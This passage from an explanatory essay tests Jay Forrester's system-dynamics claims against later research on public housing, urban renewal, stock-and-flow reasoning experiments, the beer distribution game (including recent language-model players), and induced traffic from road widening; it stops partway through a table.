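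Averch and Levine (1971), in *Two Models of the Urban Crisis*, examined Forrester's argument alongside that of Edward Banfield, who wrote *The Unheavenly City*. They objected that Forrester would leave each city to pursue "a laissez-faire policy designed to benefit 'productive' economic forces". The journal mistakenly printed this sentence as part of a quotation from Forrester, and *Erratum* corrected the attribution. Averch and Levine had a point about whom the policy favours, but "laissez-faire" does not fit a plan in which the city demolishes thousands of homes.

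### Lowell and other towns

While the HUD committee argued about data, Forrester's group began applying the model in Lowell, an old Massachusetts mill city with 12% unemployment. Alfeld says the city's leaders adopted the advice to save land for jobs. The high school had spent a year in an empty factory known as "Factory High", and the owner offered to sell the building to the school board at a low price. The board refused so that industry could use the site. Six months later, Wang Industries bought the building and brought 1,000 jobs to the site.

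This was a success for the idea that land matters in a crowded city, but it is little evidence about low-cost housing, because nobody built or withheld any. The model's fit to Lowell's history was also loose. The group had adjusted a few parameters to match the city's growth curve, and had no hard data on past housing and employment to check the rest. Alfeld admits that too many outside factors affected Lowell for anyone to isolate the model's contribution. He still insists that the model helped, writing "We who worked there know that it did", but HUD was not persuaded.

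Marlborough, also in Massachusetts, had plenty of unused land. Alfeld became its planning director and used the theory there without mentioning it. The city repaired streets and houses, demolished buildings that were past saving, and bought hundreds of acres of woodland, partly to slow new housing on the outskirts. Alfeld reports visible improvement in most inner neighbourhoods within a few years. But any of these measures might have worked for reasons unrelated to the theory, and the city deliberately made land scarcer by buying the woodland.

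The developer of Palm Coast, a planned community in Florida, had a direct interest in the model's conclusions about housing. State rules required it to build a certain proportion of affordable homes each year. It argued that ageing homes would become affordable anyway, and that building the full quota from the start would eventually create a huge slum. Alfeld built models to support this argument. The community had 24,900 residents in 1992, in line with its growth targets, but that doesn't show what effect the required homes would have had.

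Concord, Forrester's home town, came closest to testing the link between housing and migration, although it was a wealthy suburb trying to stop its growth. A group of residents concluded from simple models that limiting homes would limit newcomers. The town restricted the expansion of its utilities and bought land that developers could have used. Its population rose from 15,000 in 1970 to only 16,500 in 1990. This fits Forrester's view that housing controls how many people come, but Alfeld offers no comparison with similar towns. Over the same period, the price of a three-bedroom house rose from $42,500 to over $300,000, and most young families could no longer afford to move in.

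## Did low-income housing make real neighbourhoods decline?

Nobody compared Lowell, Marlborough and Concord with similar towns, so it is unclear how they would have fared without Forrester's advice. Economists have since made such comparisons for much of America's public housing. Projects lowered average incomes in the neighbourhoods that received them, but did little lasting damage to neighbouring areas and did not generally harm their tenants. Much of the local decline came from concentrating very poor households in one place and then neglecting the buildings. Evidence on whole cities, which were Forrester's subject, is thinner. It is more favourable to him, but does not confirm the migration he blamed for decline.

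### Neighbourhoods with projects

The United States built about 1.4 million units of public housing between the 1930s and the 1970s. In *Building Segregation*, Bressler (2025) located more than a million of them. He then matched each census tract (a small area, usually with a few thousand residents) that received a project to one in the same county that did not. The paired tracts had similar populations, incomes, unemployment and racial mixes over the previous two decades.

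The matching is essential because housing authorities chose places that were already struggling. About 12.6% of tracts received a project, and unemployment one standard deviation higher added 4.4 percentage points to a tract's chances. A simple comparison of places with and without projects would therefore blame the housing for poverty that was there first. Bressler's estimates, relative to the matched tracts, are:

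| Outcome | Tracts with a project | Adjacent tracts |
|---|---|---|
| Population, first decade | about 15% higher | slightly lower |
| Median income, first decade | 9.5% lower | 2.7% lower |
| Median income, third decade | 15.3% lower | no clear difference |
| Median rent, third decade | 10.1% lower | no clear difference |
| Black share of residents, third decade | 5.8 points higher | little change |

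Congress wanted the programme to renew slum districts as well as house people. Neighbourhoods with projects ended up poorer than similar ones without them, so the attempt at renewal backfired.

Some of the fall in average income, however, occurs simply because the new residents are poorer. Suppose 400 households in a neighbourhood earn $50,000 each, and the city adds a project for 100 households that earn $15,000 each. Average income drops 14%, to $43,000, although nobody has become poorer. Bressler's estimates combine this effect with changes in who else lived there. The population outside public housing fell considerably in the project tracts, partly because authorities cleared old homes to make room. In tracts that had been between 1% and 12% black, many white residents also left. Forrester's model includes a similar departure of skilled workers, but he attributed it to class and did not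 include race.

The clearance also matters for Forrester's argument about land. Nearly 90% of the homes built under the Housing Act of 1937 stood on former slum sites, so they mostly replaced other homes, not factories. Forrester could reply that factories might have been built on those sites instead.

Bressler's main comparison would also miss harm that spread across a whole city. If a housing programme drew in migrants who competed for jobs all over the city, incomes would fall in both of the matched tracts. He partly addresses this by matching project tracts to tracts in other metropolitan areas, which gives similar results. But those areas were building public housing too, so citywide harm could still cancel out in the comparison.

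The arrival of poor tenants explains only part of the poverty around older housing projects. According to Boston Review, Massey and Kanaiaupuni's *Public Housing and the Concentration of Poverty* (1993) found that Chicago authorities had put projects disproportionately in poor black neighbourhoods, and that the projects then made local poverty worse, partly because better-off residents moved away.

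Newer subsidised housing has had different effects. Since 1986 a federal tax credit has paid private developers to build homes and let them at limited rents. *Who Wants Affordable Housing in Their Backyard?* (Diamond and McQuade, 2019) compared house prices at different distances from these developments before and after they opened. Nearby prices rose by about 6.5% in low-income areas, where crime also fell, and dropped by about 2.5% in higher-income areas. The gains in low-income areas are hard to reconcile with a general rule that low-income housing causes decline, though house prices measure what buyers want and not whether poor people can find work.

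### The tenants

A neighbourhood can get poorer while the people in it do better, if the newcomers moved from somewhere worse. Bressler cautions that public housing may have given many tenants better, cheaper and more stable homes than they could have found on the private market. In 1999, about two-thirds of tenants were satisfied or very satisfied with their housing.

Families who apply for public housing are in more trouble to begin with, which makes its effect on tenants hard to measure. Currie and Yelowitz found a way around this in *Are Public Housing Projects Good for Kids?* (2000). A family with a boy and a girl was entitled to an extra bedroom, so it had more reason to take a public flat than a family with two boys or two girls. Because the sex of children is a matter of chance, they could use the difference in take-up to estimate the effect of the housing itself. They found that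 families in projects lived in less crowded homes and that their children were less likely to repeat a school year. Reduced crowding was the one benefit that Forrester's model gave tenants, but the model included nothing like the schooling gain.

Growing up around projects may still have been a disadvantage. Bressler found that children from poor families in project tracts later ranked 1.7 percentiles lower in the national income distribution than those from the matched tracts. About half of this gap remained after he allowed for differences between the neighbourhoods in 1970. He warns against treating the gap as causal, since nobody knows how well children in those places did before the projects arrived.

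The best evidence that housing aid reduces work comes from Chicago, which had far more applicants for rent vouchers than vouchers to give and drew names at random. Jacob and Ludwig, in *The Effects of Housing Assistance on Labor Supply* (2012), found that using a voucher lowered participation in the labour force by about 4 percentage points and quarterly earnings by about 10%. Forrester also predicted less work among the people a housing programme was meant to help. But he attributed it to newcomers competing for scarce jobs, and the Chicago voucher holders worked less than other applicants who faced the same competition. They probably worked less because tenants with vouchers pay a share of their income in rent, and so keep less of each extra dollar they earn, and because cheaper housing makes it easier to get by on less work. Someone who chooses to work a few hours less because the rent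 is affordable may well be better off.

### Concentration, siting and repairs

Moving to Opportunity, a federal experiment that began in 1994, came close to separating the effects of subsidised housing from those of the poverty around it. More than 4,000 families from very poor neighbourhoods in five cities entered a lottery. According to CityLab's *For the Urban Poor, a Downside to Residential Mobility* (2012), some stayed in their public housing, some received ordinary vouchers, and some received vouchers they could use only where fewer than 10% of people were poor. All three groups could have a subsidised home, but the lottery influenced where that home was likely to be.

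The adults who moved did not earn measurably more, although HUD's final evaluation in 2011 found some improvements in their health. The results for young children took longer to appear. Chetty, Hendren and Katz, in *The Effects of Exposure to Better Neighborhoods on Children* (2016), found that children who moved to low-poverty areas before they were 13 earned about 31% more in their mid-twenties. Those who moved as teenagers did no better and perhaps slightly worse. For younger children, then, the harm came from concentrated poverty rather than from the housing subsidy itself.

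Governments had helped to create this concentration. White neighbourhoods often had the political power to keep projects out. In the 1950s the Philadelphia Housing Authority proposed 21 projects, and protests from white communities stopped many of them. Bressler traced 12 neighbourhoods where a proposed project was never built, and they had been far whiter than the neighbourhoods that got one. Nationally, Goering, Kamely and Richardson, in *The Location and Racial Composition of Public Housing in the United States*, found that most black tenants of public housing lived in areas of concentrated poverty, while most white tenants lived in areas with much less poverty and segregation.

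The timing of the harm also suggests that cheap homes were not the only cause. In *The Local Economic Effects of Public Housing in the United States, 1940–1970*, Shester (2013) found that by 1970, counties with a lot of public housing had lower family incomes, lower property values and more low-income families than counties with less. She found no such harm in 1950 or 1960, though many of the same buildings were already standing.

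This resembles the conflict between short-run and long-run effects that Forrester warned about, but the delay has more than one possible cause. Shester's 2011 dissertation, *American Public Housing's Origins and Effects*, left open whether the harm takes decades to build up or whether something particular to the 1960s made public housing harmful. Boston Review sets out her case that changes in how authorities ran the projects were responsible. Congress had kept construction costs low, so the buildings wore out quickly. Rent ceilings and small maintenance budgets then left managers without money for repairs. Tighter eligibility rules also reserved places for the neediest families, and the projects lost the working families who had once lived alongside them.

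Pruitt-Igoe in St Louis, which opened in 1954 as a model development, had all of these problems and had been demolished by the mid-1970s. Critics often blamed its high-rise design. Tall buildings may make the effects of poor management worse, but high-rise projects do not have to fail. New York's housing authority has run them for decades, and scholars whom Bressler cites regard it as unusually good at handling the problems that ruined projects elsewhere. It did not demolish any of its towers under HOPE VI, the federal redevelopment programme.

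A projection that left out the rent rules and the repair budget could still have correctly predicted decline by 1970, but for the wrong reason. The reason matters because a city can fix roofs and mix incomes without giving up on low-income housing.

### What happened after demolition?

The largest real test of something like Forrester's demolition plan was the federal urban renewal programme, which financed more than 2,100 projects between 1949 and 1974. In *The Economic Effects of Slum Clearance and Urban Renewal*, Collins and Shester (2010) compared cities in states that were quick to pass laws allowing them to take part with cities in slower states. If the delays were otherwise unrelated to cities' prospects, differences between the two groups can be attributed to the programme. Cities with greater access to it generally had better outcomes, including higher incomes and property values.

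Collins and Shester also found that changes in the cities' demographics did not drive these gains. This supports Forrester's case, because it means that cities did not improve just by pushing poor people out. But the programme also paid for repairs, planning and building-code enforcement, so the gains may not have come from clearance. A citywide average can also rise while families who lose their homes do badly.

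The best-known evidence on those families comes from Chicago. In the 1990s its housing authority began demolishing high-rise projects and gave the tenants vouchers to rent privately. Brian Jacob, in *Public Housing, Housing Vouchers, and Student Achievement* (2004), compared children from the demolished buildings with children from similar buildings that stayed up. The two groups' school results did not differ, perhaps because most families had moved to neighbourhoods and schools much like those they left. Eric Chyn followed such children into adulthood in *Moved to Opportunity* (2018) and found gains that the test scores had not shown. Those whose buildings came down were about 9% more likely to have a job and earned about 16% more than those whose buildings stayed up.

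These results support getting children out of the worst projects, but the vouchers were part of the treatment. Forrester's plan did not include any.

Between 1993 and 2010 HOPE VI put $17 billion of public and private money into 262 projects, which had housed an average of 1,355 people each. Developers replaced them with smaller buildings, in which 57% of homes were public housing and the rest were tax-credit or market-rate units. Chetty, Diamond and colleagues (2026), in *Creating High-Opportunity Neighborhoods*, used tax records to compare these sites with similar projects that did not receive the money:

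| Group | Effect of HOPE VI |
|---|---|
| All adults living in the neighbourhood | Average household income 45% higher |
| Adults who had lived in the old projects | No change in income |
| Children who moved into the new public housing | Earnings about 16% higher around age 30; 17% more likely to attend college |
| Boys who moved into the new public housing | 20% less likely to be in prison or jail as adults |

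The changes in the first two rows are the reverse of what happened when the projects were built. Neighbourhood income had fallen when poor tenants arrived, and it rose when richer ones did, without any effect on what a given adult earned. *Neighborhood Revitalization and Residential Sorting* (Staiger, Palloni and Voorheis, 2024) likewise found that most of the original residents moved away and were not the main beneficiaries.

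The children's gains have a different explanation, most likely contact with better-off neighbours. The old projects had been socially isolated from the surrounding area, and children gained nothing from redevelopment where the peers living nearby had the lowest incomes. Some rebuilt sites screened tenants more strictly, with credit and criminal-record checks, and may have admitted families whose children would have done well anyway. Chetty and colleagues therefore compared children who moved into the same project in the same year but lived there for different numbers of years. Each extra year raised their household income in adulthood by 2.77%, and comparisons between siblings gave similar results. Lower density alone can't explain the gains either, because they were similar in a comparison of rebuilt sites with projects that authorities had only partly demolished.

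HOPE VI improved children's prospects without changing the local job market, which largely governs upward mobility in Forrester's model. Redevelopment cost about $168,200 in public funds per unit, less than the estimated $218,800 that ten years of occupancy by families with children would add to the children's lifetime earnings.

That calculation excludes the losses to people who had to leave. Only 27.6% of the original households had returned by 2014. Some of the others had vouchers or would have moved anyway, but others faced stricter screening, and there were fewer public homes to return to. In *Urban Renewal and Inequality*, Almagro, Chyn and Stuart tried to count such losses using a model of Chicago's housing market estimated from data. They concluded that the demolitions made low-income minority households worse off and white households better off. In their model, rebuilding more of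 the public housing would have reduced the gap.

Jarzynka simulated a version of HOPE VI that could worsen employment, but that version was closer to a building programme with some demolition. The real programme usually left fewer public homes, which made it nearer to Forrester's own advice, except that most of the land went back to housing.

### Cheap homes in shrinking cities

Edward Glaeser and Joseph Gyourko gave the closest modern counterpart to Forrester's mechanism in *Urban Decline and Durable Housing* (2005). They observed that developers can build homes quickly, but homes take decades to disappear. Suppose a house costs $150,000 to build, but buyers will pay only $90,000 after the city's main industry closes. Developers stop building, but the sound houses stay standing. If 0.5% of the homes fall out of use each year, 90% are still there after twenty years. Prices therefore drop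 sharply while the population shrinks slowly.

Cheap housing in a declining city affects who stays and who moves in. A highly skilled worker would lose more in wages by living there than they would save on housing, but someone who earns little anywhere, or who has retired, may save more than they lose. Glaeser and Gyourko found that declining American cities did attract people with less education, consistent with this reasoning. Their lower skills could then make the city less appealing to employers.

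Forrester described much the same trap in 1969. But Glaeser and Gyourko put the initial cause outside the city, in falling demand for its products or its location, while Forrester's city declines because its land fills up and its buildings age. In their account, land in a declining city is cheap, so housing doesn't keep businesses out by taking up the sites they need. This fits Detroit's tens of thousands of empty lots better than Forrester's full city does.

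Prices also matter more in their account. People with low incomes accept fewer opportunities in return for cheaper homes, and may be better off for it. Demolishing sound homes would take away this compensation without bringing back the lost industry. Building more homes in such a city is poor value, as Forrester said, because buyers won't pay what the homes cost to build. The same reasoning gives no grounds for refusing to build in a city where rents are high and homes are scarce.

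### Did housing programmes draw people to cities?

Forrester was right that cheap old housing can keep poor people in places with few jobs, and that large housing projects can leave their own neighbourhoods poorer. The record of urban renewal also partly supports his view that clearing run-down areas can help a city. But his broader claim that low-income housing harms the people it is meant to help does not fit the evidence on tenants. The gains near tax-credit developments also show that such housing does not always make poor neighbourhoods decline.

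None of this shows whether housing programmes attract poor people from other cities, which is the link Forrester's argument most depends on. Shester's comparison of counties comes closest to testing it. Counties with a lot of public housing had less educated populations in 1970, and this accounted for part of the harm. That could mean that poor people moved in, as Forrester predicted, or that better-off people moved out. The same counties also had lower population densities, which makes a large net influx unlikely, but poor people could still have moved in if more people left.

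There are reasons to expect the pull to be weak. According to Scholars Strategy Network's *Have Reforms in U.S. Housing Assistance Reduced Neighborhood Poverty?*, only about a quarter of eligible low-income families receive housing assistance. The waiting lists that Jarzynka thought would deter newcomers could also be long. Philadelphia's list for vouchers had 47,000 people on it.

The real programme was also much smaller than the simulated one. Boston Review notes that public housing never sheltered more than about 3% of Americans, while Forrester's programme aimed to house 5% of the underemployed every year for fifty years. A programme that large might attract migrants even if the real one did not. A proper test would have to follow moves between cities that received very different amounts of housing money for reasons unrelated to their economies. None of the studies described here does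 this. Those with the strongest designs compare buildings, neighbourhoods, or families who had already applied for help.

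## Do people misjudge stocks, flows and delays?

Laboratory tasks, where the experimenters know the correct answers, test Forrester's claims about human judgment more directly than evidence on housing, which can't settle them. The tasks support his claim that educated people often misjudge how quantities accumulate and how delays affect the things they control. They give much less support to his stronger claim that intuition usually points people in the wrong direction.

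### The department store

This table gives the number of people who enter and leave a department store in each of twelve minutes.

| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entering | 9 | 10 | 9 | 14 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 8 |
| Leaving | 8 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 13 | 11 | 15 | 12 |

When do the most people enter, and when do the most leave? When is the store fullest, and when is it emptiest?

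The table shows directly that the most people enter in minute 4 and the most leave in minute 11. Finding when the store is fullest and emptiest takes a little more thought, but doesn't require knowing how many people were inside at the start. The crowd grows through minute 6 because more people enter than leave. In minute 7 eight people enter and eight leave, and after that the crowd shrinks, so the store is fullest at minute 7, with 12 more people than at the start. It loses 24 over the last five minutes, so it is emptiest at the end.

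The task comes from *All Models Are Wrong* (2002) by John Sterman, who has led much of this research at MIT. In *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008) gave 173 graduate students a longer version, with a graph of people entering and leaving a store over 30 minutes. All had taken calculus, and 71% had a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. About 95% could say when the most people entered and when the most left, but only 44% could say when the store was fullest, and 31% when it was emptiest.

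The most common mistake was to confuse the size of the crowd with its rate of change. About 29% of the students thought the store was fullest when the crowd was growing fastest, and 30% thought it was emptiest when the crowd was shrinking fastest. Cronin and colleagues attribute such answers to a "correlation heuristic", the assumption that a stock rises and falls in step with its flows. They tested this by asking another 282 students to draw the number of people in the store beneath a graph of the flows. Only 54% drew the right shape, and 71% of the wrong drawings copied the shape of the inflow or the net flow (inflow minus outflow).

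People have the same trouble with water. In *Bathtub Dynamics*, Booth Sweeney and Sterman (2000) showed graduate students a picture of a bathtub with graphs of the water running in and draining out, and asked them to sketch the water level. According to Cronin and Gonzalez (2007), only 36% got it right.

These results fit Forrester's view that people know the parts of a system better than its overall behaviour. Nearly everyone could read the flows, but most couldn't work out the stock. The results fit less well with his explanation that people learn the wrong lessons for complex systems from simple ones, such as a glass of water. The store is simpler than the glass, since it has no feedback, and people still got it wrong. People who can't sketch the water level in a bath can still fill one without it overflowing, probably because they can see the water and turn off the tap.

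### Do effort and better graphs help?

Cronin and colleagues changed the task in several ways to find out what caused the errors:

| Students | Version of the task | Fullest minute correct | Emptiest minute correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | 30-minute line graph | 44% | 31% |
| MIT | 12-minute line graph | 52% | 41% |
| MIT | 12-minute bar graph | 69% | 55% |
| MIT | 12-minute table | 54% | 45% |
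| MIT | 12-minute written description | 47% | 42% |
| George Mason | 30-minute graph, no reward | 19% | 22% |
| George Mason | 30-minute graph, could leave early if correct | 16% | 13% |
| George Mason | 5-minute graph | 8% | 16% |
| George Mason | 5-minute graph after a counting exercise | 27% | 38% |

None of these changes eliminated the error, although bar graphs may have reduced it. The bar-graph group did 17 percentage points better than the line-graph group at finding the minute when the store was fullest, but each group had only about 64 people, so the difference could be real or due to chance. In another comparison, Carnegie Mellon undergraduates did no better when the story was about a bathtub instead of a store, but only 13 of them received the bathtub version.

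The George Mason students had good reason to try hard, because they could leave as soon as they had answered everything correctly and otherwise had to stay for up to an hour. The experimenter marked wrong answers and handed the sheet back without explanation. After two attempts only 28% had found the fullest minute, and after six attempts 81% had, though some may have succeeded by eliminating wrong answers. A few students never got the right answer, and many were incredulous when told they were wrong.

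In the counting exercise, ten people entered an empty store every minute and five left, and students had to write down how many were inside after each of five minutes. Nearly half got it wrong, and most of these wrote 5 every time instead of 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25. None of the students who failed this exercise could then find the minute on the graph when the store was fullest, compared with about half of those who passed.

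*Do People Possess a Global and Ordinal Understanding of Accumulation?* objects that such tasks test two abilities at once. A person may understand that a stock rises when more flows in than out, yet fail a problem that seems to require adding up dozens of numbers. This could explain some of the errors with the original graph, and perhaps some of the answers that the fullest minute "can't be determined". It doesn't explain the drawings, which required no arithmetic, and it doesn't easily explain the students who wrote "5" five times.

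Prompting people to think analytically doesn't seem to solve the problem either. *Does Analytical Thinking Improve Understanding of Accumulation?* reproduced the failure with 400 participants and found that an analytical question beforehand helped only slightly. Formal training might help more, but when Sterman examined this in *Does Formal System Dynamics Training Improve People's Understanding of Accumulation?*, he noted that there was little evidence for its benefits, although many in his field assumed it would work.

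### Carbon dioxide in the bath

People make the same error about climate change. Carbon dioxide in the atmosphere is a stock. Emissions add to it, and oceans and plants reduce it. Suppose people emit 10 units a year and oceans and plants remove 5. If emissions fall to 8 and removal stays the same, the stock still grows by 3 units a year. It stops growing only when emissions fall to 5.

In a 2007 study, Sterman and Booth Sweeney tested whether people understand how emissions affect the concentration of greenhouse gases. According to Cronin and colleagues, the vast majority of adults expected the concentration to follow the same pattern as emissions, and so thought it could stabilise while emissions continuously exceeded removal. Someone who believes this will think that slowing the growth of emissions is enough, and will support a policy that is too weak, though still in the right direction.

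### How the beer game works

Unlike the store and bathtub tasks, the beer distribution game requires people to make decisions, and it adds delays and other players. MIT developed the game to teach management students. Sterman (1987) described an experiment with it in *Modeling Managerial Behavior* and published the experiment in a journal two years later.

Four players run a beer supply chain. Customers buy from the retailer, who orders from the wholesaler, who orders from the distributor, who orders from the factory, which brews the beer. Each week the players receive deliveries, fill the orders that have reached them and decide how much to order. An order takes a week to reach the supplier and the beer takes another two weeks to arrive, or longer if the supplier has run out.

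Holding a case of beer costs $0.50 a week, and owing one to a customer costs $1.00. The team tries to keep its total cost down, but the players aren't allowed to talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. Each player puts a dollar into a kitty, which goes to the team with the lowest cost.

Everyone starts with 12 cases in stock and 4 cases a week moving through the chain. In week 5, customers start buying 8 cases a week, and they continue to buy exactly 8 until the game ends at around week 36. This single change is the only outside disturbance. Sterman's averages for eleven teams were:

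| | Customers | Retailer | Wholesaler | Distributor | Factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest weekly order (cases) | 8 | 15 | 19 | 27 | 32 |
| Week of highest order | 5 | 16 | 16 | 21 | 20 |
| Cost | – | $383 | $635 | $630 | $380 |
| Cost under benchmark rule | – | $46 | $50 | $54 | $54 |

Customers increased their weekly orders by 4 cases, and the factory eventually increased its own by 28. This growth in order swings along the supply chain is called the *bullwhip effect*. Stocks ran out and backlogs built up, and then most players received far more beer than they could sell. The average team spent $2,028, about ten times the $204 it would have spent under a simple ordering rule.

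The benchmark is a little unfair to the players. Sterman searched for the rule settings that gave the lowest cost in this game, while the players didn't know that demand would change once and then stay constant. Still, this advantage seems unlikely to explain a tenfold difference.

### Forgotten orders

Sterman found that a short formula described most players' decisions well:

order = expected demand + a × (target − stock − b × beer on order)

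Here *a* is the share of a shortage that the player tries to correct each week, and *b* is the share of the beer already on order that the player takes into account. If the formula gives a negative number, the player orders nothing. On average, the formula explained 71% of the variation in a player's orders.

The main problem was the low value of *b*, which averaged 0.34. Suppose a wholesaler is 12 cases short, deliveries take three weeks, and she tries to correct the whole shortage at once. If *b* is 1, she orders 12 extra cases and then waits, but if *b* is 0, she orders 12 extra cases in each of the three weeks before any arrive and ends up with 36. Sterman compares the second case to a restaurant customer who orders another dinner every time the waiter passes because he is still hungry.

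One factory player ignored beer on order completely. When the distributor's orders rose from 4 to 20 cases a week, the factory's rose from 4 to 50, and its stock later reached 69 cases. Another factory player counted all the beer on order. That factory's distributor raised its orders to 50 cases a week, but the factory's orders rose by less. So one careful player could calm the system even though the other players ordered badly.

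After each game, Sterman asked the players to sketch what customers had bought. Most drew a large wave that rose to between 12 and 40 cases and then collapsed. They blamed fickle customers for swings they had created themselves, and some refused to believe the real figures. This is very close to Forrester's explanation of the employment swings at General Electric.

### Would real managers do better?

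Players in the beer game are short of both time and information, but other experiments suggest that their reasoning is also part of the problem. In Sterman's (1989) *Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making*, participants each managed investment in a simulated economy, alone, with full information and no time limit, and still produced large cycles. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, told beer-game players how likely each level of customer demand was, and the bullwhip effect persisted. When players could also see one another's stocks, the swings shrank but did not disappear, according to the summary in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025).

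Experience in business doesn't seem to help much either. Sterman's players included executives as well as students, and several later studies found that managers and students get comparable results. But an experienced manager is still a beginner at the beer game, and real companies have records and software to track their orders. Sterman thought it "not credible" that individual managers forget goods on order. He suspected that in real markets they overlook their competitors' orders instead. If ten developers each see a shortage of offices and start building, none may know about the other nine.

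Industrial data show a pattern like the one in the game. Between 1947 and 1987, American production of materials fluctuated around its trend by about 10%, compared with 6% for consumer goods. But this is weak evidence that managers misjudge delays, because the bullwhip effect also has other causes. Firms order in large batches, stock up when prices are low and exaggerate their orders when they expect suppliers to ration goods, all of which can make sense for the individual firm.

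*Learning How Accumulation Works* gives a better example of a mistake outside the laboratory. Before the 2008 Olympics, the authorities in Beijing had ample motivation and expertise, but they still underestimated how long the city's stock of air pollution would take to clear.

### Language models in the beer game

Researchers have recently replaced the human players with language models. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) found that teams of identical models reliably produced the bullwhip effect, even with clear information about demand. Their orders varied much less than those of human players, and sharing information reduced the swings for most groups.

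In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) compared models with more than 100 students who had played the game at Georgia Tech. When the models shared no information, many older ones had costs about ten times as high as the students'. Newer models with better reasoning did far better. For example, replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini cut costs by 70%. The best set-up used Qwen-3 4B, a small model, and had costs up to 80% lower than the student teams'. But its models also had carefully written instructions, shared data and limits on their orders, none of which players have in the classic game.

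Models with good average results also behaved erratically. The same model could make quite different decisions in identical games, and the differences grew as they passed up the chain and as the weeks went by. Combining several answers from a model did not solve this. Further training that rewarded models for reducing the whole chain's costs helped most.

The models learned from human writing and may have picked up human habits, so their failures don't prove that every kind of mind would do badly at the game. Their successes are more informative because, like the success of Sterman's careful factory player, they show that a player can do well in a system with long delays without changing its basic structure.

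### From misjudgement to harmful policy

Errors about accumulation show that people can misjudge a system, but not that their policies will usually make things worse. A misjudged policy can be too weak, too strong or too slow and still do some good.

Sterman's beer game teams did better on average than they would have by ignoring the rise in demand. If every player had kept ordering 4 cases a week, the retailer would have run out of beer in week 7, and the backlog would have grown by 4 cases a week, reaching 116 by week 36. At the game's prices, this would have cost the team about $2,400. The real teams' costs averaged $2,028, so they achieved less than a fifth of the saving that the benchmark rule made possible. With only eleven teams, this margin is uncertain, and some teams probably did worse than if they had ignored the rise. Even so, the results provide no evidence that players' decisions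 usually backfire, although the game was designed to expose bad intuition.

The people who made mistakes about climate and Beijing's air expected too much from a step in the right direction, but their mistakes didn't lead them in the wrong direction either. They could still cause harm if they gave up on a sound policy because it seemed not to be working.

Some students in the store experiment made a more dangerous mistake. In one version, the number of people entering rose throughout, but more people were always leaving, so the crowd shrank. More than half of the students drew this correctly, but nearly a fifth drew the crowd growing. Someone who made this mistake about a fishery might see more young fish each year and allow more fishing, which would backfire if the catch already exceeded the number being added.

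## Does widening roads relieve congestion?

Widening a busy road usually relieves congestion for a while, until new traffic fills most or all of the added space. This was one of Forrester's examples, and researchers have since measured it more thoroughly than any of the others. In American cities, traffic on the biggest roads grows about as fast as the roads do, which implies an offset share close to 1. Drivers end up with roughly the delays they would have had without the new lanes, so the policy loses its benefit but does not backfire.

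### How a wider road fills up

Suppose the drive to work takes 40 minutes at rush hour, and an extra lane cuts it to 30. Drivers who used back streets move to the main road. People who left home at six to avoid the queue now leave at half past seven. Some bus passengers start to drive, and some people make trips they would have skipped before. The textbook *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) lists these responses as changes in route, departure time, means of travel, destination and number of trips. The extra travel is called *induced demand*.

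Each additional car slows the road a little, so the time saving shrinks until it no longer attracts anyone. Some parts of this balancing loop work much faster than others. A driver can change route tomorrow, but moving house or opening a warehouse near a new junction takes years. Duranton and Turner (2011), in *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion*, cite their earlier estimate that 10% more road in a city raises its population by 1.3% after ten years and 2% after twenty. A traffic count in the first year would miss most of that growth. The estimate gives some support to Forrester's attractiveness principle, since people did move to cities that had improved in one respect, though slowly and in modest numbers.

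Planners can miss the loop too, because the simplest traffic models assume a fixed set of trips and let drivers choose only their routes. Rodier, Gibb and Zhang (2025), in *Sensitivity Testing of Induced Highway Travel in the Sacramento Regional Travel Demand*, warn that a model that omits induced travel will underestimate both traffic and congestion when planners compare building a road with not building it.

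### From elasticity to offset share

Few people on either side of the argument deny that wider roads attract some traffic. The policy paper *Can We Build Our Way Out of Urban Traffic Congestion* (2020) treats the dispute as one about how much traffic they attract. Economists express this as an *elasticity*, the percentage by which traffic grows when road space grows by 1%.

Widening roads is meant to reduce the traffic on each lane. If a city with 100 units of traffic on 100 units of lane added 10% more lanes and nobody changed their driving, traffic per lane would fall by 9.1% (100 ÷ 110 ≈ 0.909).

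| Elasticity | Traffic after widening | Change in traffic per lane | Offset share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | −9.1% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 105 | −4.5% | 0.5 |
| 1 | 110 | none | 1 |
| 1.2 | 112 | +1.8% | 1.2 |

The offset share equals the elasticity when congestion is measured by traffic per lane. The relationship is less exact for delay, because a few extra cars slow a nearly full road much more than a quiet one. With an elasticity of 0.5, drivers might keep either more or less than half of the time saving. With an elasticity of 1, every lane is as busy as before, so there is no reason to expect traffic to move faster.

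### What happened in American cities

Duranton and Turner used traffic records for 228 American metropolitan areas in 1983, 1993 and 2003. For each area, they compared the length of its interstate highways, multiplied by the number of lanes, with the total distance vehicles drove on them. The simplest comparison between areas, with adjustments for population and geography, gave an elasticity of 0.86. When they followed the same areas over time, the elasticity was 1.00.

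Neither figure proves that roads cause traffic. Governments may build roads where they expect traffic to grow, in which case the two would rise together even if new lanes attracted no extra driving. Duranton and Turner therefore used *instruments*, things that influence how much road a city has but have no other connection to how much people drive there now. Their three instruments were a 1947 plan for the interstate network, the railways of 1898, and the routes of explorers between 1835 and 1850. Many old railway lines later became roads, and a railway company in 1898 could hardly have foreseen the traffic of 1993. A city's size could still connect the old routes to modern driving, so the comparison also had to allow for population.

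They estimated an elasticity of 1.03, with a margin of error of about 0.2 either way, using only the differences in road space that these old routes predict. Used separately, the highway plan gave 1.10, the railways 1.03 and the explorers' routes 0.75, all of which indicate a large response. The combined estimate is higher than the one from the simple comparison, which suggests that governments had, if anything, built more roads where demand was weak, so reverse causation was hiding part of the effect.

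For other major urban roads, the elasticity was between 0.67 and 0.89. The old routes do not predict where these roads are, so Duranton and Turner could not check for reverse causation in the same way, and they treat this result as suggestive.

They also tried to work out where the new interstate traffic came from:

| Source | Share of new traffic |
|---|---|
| Residents driving more | 9–39% |
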